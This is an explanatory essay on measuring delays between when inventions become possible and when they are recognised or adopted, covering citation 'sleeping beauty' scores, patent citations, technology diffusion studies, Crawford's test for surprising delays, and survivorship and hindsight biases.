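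Suppose a paper gets no citations for 40 years and then 40 in a single year. The line rises by one citation a year, so *B* is 1 + 2 + … + 39, or 780. If the same burst comes after only four years, *B* is 10 + 20 + 30, or 60. A paper that climbs steadily to 40 citations scores zero. A paper that waits 20 years and then gets 80 citations in one year scores 760, almost as much as the paper that waited 40 years. Because *B* depends on both the length of the neglect and the size of the later success, a given score doesn't correspond to a particular number of years. Ke and colleagues dated the awakening separately, as the year when the citation curve lies farthest from the line.

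They found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance does not explain the high ones. When they reshuffled the citations among physics papers at random, no paper scored more than 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. These are five of the 15 papers with the highest scores:

| Paper | Published | Awakened | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
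| Pearson, on a method for summarising data | 1901 | 2002 | 101 |
| Freundlich, on how substances in solution stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 | 96 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 59 |
| Turkevich and colleagues, on making tiny gold particles | 1951 | 1997 | 46 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 |

The people who could use a result often worked in another field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 percent got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper describing a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted the network as a standard test for their methods.

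Potter quotes the historian Joan Bromberg on a similar gap in engineering. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, combined an idea that physicists had known for more than 30 years with one that engineers knew well. But when Charles Townes put them together in 1951, few people in either group knew enough about the other's work to think of combining them.

The dates in the table overstate how long scientists missed something valuable. Graphite oxide became much more interesting after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Before that, its recipe was less useful, as gasoline was before cars, so neglecting it was less of an oversight than neglecting Gallager's codes. Researchers can also know a result well without citing it often. Physicists, for example, had argued about the Einstein paper since it appeared. Finally, 13 of the top 15 papers awakened between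 1994 and 2007, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the growth of scientific publishing, online search or research on new materials.

Patents are closer to a commitment, because somebody has to pay for them. Van Raan and Winnink (2017), in *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, studied 282 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science that had received at most one citation every two years for a decade. Patents cited 44 of them, or 16 percent. For those 44, the first patent citation came an average of 8.5 years after publication, and this delay shortened between 1990 and 2002.

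Engineers sometimes noticed a paper before scientists did. A 1991 paper on a new kind of switching chip went uncited in scientific publications for five years, but a patent cited it in 1993. Counts of scientific citations can therefore miss early recognition by industry. Patent citations are imperfect evidence too, because an examiner may have added the reference or the inventor may have written the paper.

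### How long technologies take to spread

Economists have measured a later stage, the arrival of technologies in different countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer technologies to bring the total to 31 and found an average of 41 years. Both papers found that the delay has shortened.

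The economists infer these dates from how the use of a technology grows. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Martí Mestieri treat each country's growth curve as a copy of a common curve, shifted later in time and up or down. If one country has 100 telephones per 1,000 people in 1950, a second country that follows the same curve 20 years later at half the height will have 50 per 1,000 in 1970. The 20 years are the delay in arrival, and the difference in height reflects the intensity of use. Delays have become more similar across countries while intensity has become less so, which means a technology can now reach a poor country fairly soon and still serve few people there.

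These averages are weak evidence of when anyone first saw a technology's value. One country may have used it for decades before the average country adopted it, and a government that understands electric power may still be unable to afford power lines.

People in computing often use a rule of thumb that a new idea takes about thirty years to come into wide use. Figures from the roboticist Rodney Brooks imply at least this long. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that an idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He says software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing to make, because some users wait to see how it works out for others and some do not want to change how they work. He thinks many bad predictions come from confusing one of these stages with another.

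### Why the figures can't be compared

The table sets these studies beside the four dates.

| Study | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Physics | A working example becomes possible, before the ready date | Ready date | 10 years or less for most inventions after 1900 |
| *Measuring hardware overhang* | A PC becomes fast enough for a later program, before the ready date | Ready date (Deep Blue's win) | 3 years |
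| Ke and colleagues | Publication, often close to the ready date | A surge of citations, usually after the recognition date | Decades in extreme cases |
| van Raan and Winnink | Publication | First patent to cite the paper, roughly the recognition date | 8.5 years on average |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention, usually the ready date | Arrival in a country, after the recognition date but often before general use | 45 years on average |
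| Brooks | A new research idea, before the ready date | General use | 30 years or more |

No row includes the cost-change date, so the delays don't show how long recognition took. For example, a machine might be first demonstrated in 1950, become worth its price in 1980, receive investment from a second group in 1983, and reach the average country in 1995. A study of diffusion would report a delay of 45 years, but only the three years from 1980 to 1983 are recognition lag. If the second group had invested in 1994, the lag would have been 14 years and the study could still have reported 45. For the same reason, these delays may have shortened over time because costs fell faster, even if people became no quicker to notice value.

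Citation studies have the same weakness, because they would count all the years researchers neglected Gallager's codes, including those when the codes required too much computation to be practical.

### When a delay needs explaining

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has proposed a test that does take costs into account. In his Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he counts the delay only from when an invention meets two conditions. It must be technically possible, including the science, components, materials and manufacturing methods it needs, and there must be a market for it at a price somebody will pay. A prototype that breaks down too often or works too slowly does not count. His starting point is therefore close to the cost-change date.

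Even then, Crawford expects a wait, because somebody has to have the idea, be free to work on it, find money and try many versions that fail. The wait should be shorter when more people do research, when they communicate quickly, when the market is large and when there is no taboo against the invention. He considers a delay of many years normal for recent inventions, several decades for those of the 18th and 19th centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. He is not surprised that more than 50 years passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, or that suitcases went without wheels for so long, since the market was small.

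Crawford compares invention to the random motion of molecules, which is unpredictable for each molecule but regular for a large number of them. A simple calculation develops the comparison. Suppose *N* people are capable of making an invention, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in any year. The average wait is about 1/(*Np*) years, and the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is about *e*^(−*Npt*). If *p* is one in a thousand, the results are:

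| Capable inventors | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 74% |
| 100 | 10 years | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | practically zero |

A 30-year delay is much more surprising in a field of a thousand people than in a field of ten. Some long waits also happen by chance. If Potter's 166 inventions all had the same average wait, about eight (166 × *e*^(−3)) would take more than three times the average. Hardly any would take ten times the average, so the most extreme cases probably need another explanation.

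The calculation assumes that people make their attempts independently. A thousand experts who have all learned the same mistaken belief may be no more likely to make a discovery than a few people. Coding theorists' mistaken belief about the cutoff rate may have delayed the rediscovery of Gallager's codes in this way.

One of Crawford's readers objected that his test is hard to prove wrong because it can explain any delay by pointing to social conditions. Crawford could not immediately think of a delay it didn't explain. The objection is fair as long as he judges what is normal after seeing how long the delay was. He could answer it by estimating the number of capable people and the size of the market before looking up when the invention appeared.

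### Only successes enter the count

Historians can date an invention only if somebody eventually made it. Useful things that people could build today but have not thought of may have been possible for decades, and none of these studies include them. History books also tend to leave out inventions that failed to find a market. Korean printers used movable type before Gutenberg, but Crawford points out that their press had little influence.

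According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, the chance that a deeply neglected paper will awaken, or start to be cited often, falls rapidly as the neglect goes on. Some papers that never awaken are worthless, but others are presumably valuable, and it is impossible to distinguish the two by citation counts.

Counting only successes can make typical delays look too short, even in a complete list of inventions. Suppose half of all ideas wait 5 years after they become possible and half wait 80, and the number of ideas becoming possible each year doubles every 30 years. The slow ideas that inventors carry out this year became possible 75 years before the fast ones, when new possibilities were only about a sixth as common (2^(−75/30), or 0.18). Slow ideas therefore make up only 15 percent of this year's inventions, although they are half of all ideas. If the growth in new possibilities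 sped up, the average gap would appear to fall over time even if nobody got any quicker. This could account for part of the fall that Potter found.

Collections of striking examples have the opposite bias, because people write about inventions that seem late, such as the bicycle and the wheeled suitcase, and rarely about ones that arrived on time. Potter's study is more useful than these collections because he used an existing list of inventions rather than choosing them for their delays.

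### Hindsight and guessed dates

An old idea looks more obvious to people who know how it turned out. Potter's imaginary team has a large advantage over real inventors because it knows what to build. In a later Construction Physics essay, *The Invention Algorithm*, he describes invention as a search through a vast number of possible arrangements, which gets much easier once the inventor has the basic concept. Paul Lauterbur was explaining to a friend why magnetic resonance could not produce images when he realised how it could. A team told to build a scanner would have started with that insight.

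Hindsight about the concept adds little to the estimate when the concept was already common knowledge. People had the idea of an electric lamp decades before Edison worked on it, and the idea of a heavier-than-air flying machine nearly a century before the Wright brothers. Practical difficulties accounted for most of the time in both cases.

A delay that seems surprisingly long often turns out to be shorter on closer study. Crawford was surprised that navies did not use flags to send detailed messages until the late 1700s. He then learned that sailors needed telescopes to read the flags from a distance, so the delay began much later than he had thought. Similarly, a surgical mask is only a piece of cloth, but nobody had a reason to invent one before the germ theory of disease. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Crawford complains that people arguing about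 such cases often talk past one another, and he asks for more precision about what they mean.

Even a careful answer is partly a guess. For 20 of the inventions, Potter had Claude find a source for every checkable claim, and about 97 percent of the claims were right. Correct dates do not prove that the model has found the real obstacle, so he also read its reasoning about inventions he knew well, including the Fleming valve, an early electronic component that lets current flow in only one direction.

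Claude reasoned that the valve depended on an effect that Edison noticed in his lamps in 1883. It put the earliest plausible date between 1883 and 1890, and the date when several teams would probably have succeeded in the late 1890s. John Ambrose Fleming patented the valve in 1904. Claude's account therefore allows a gap of 21, 14 or about 7 years, depending on the starting date. Most gaps after 1900 are 10 years or less, so uncertainty of this size can be larger than the delay.
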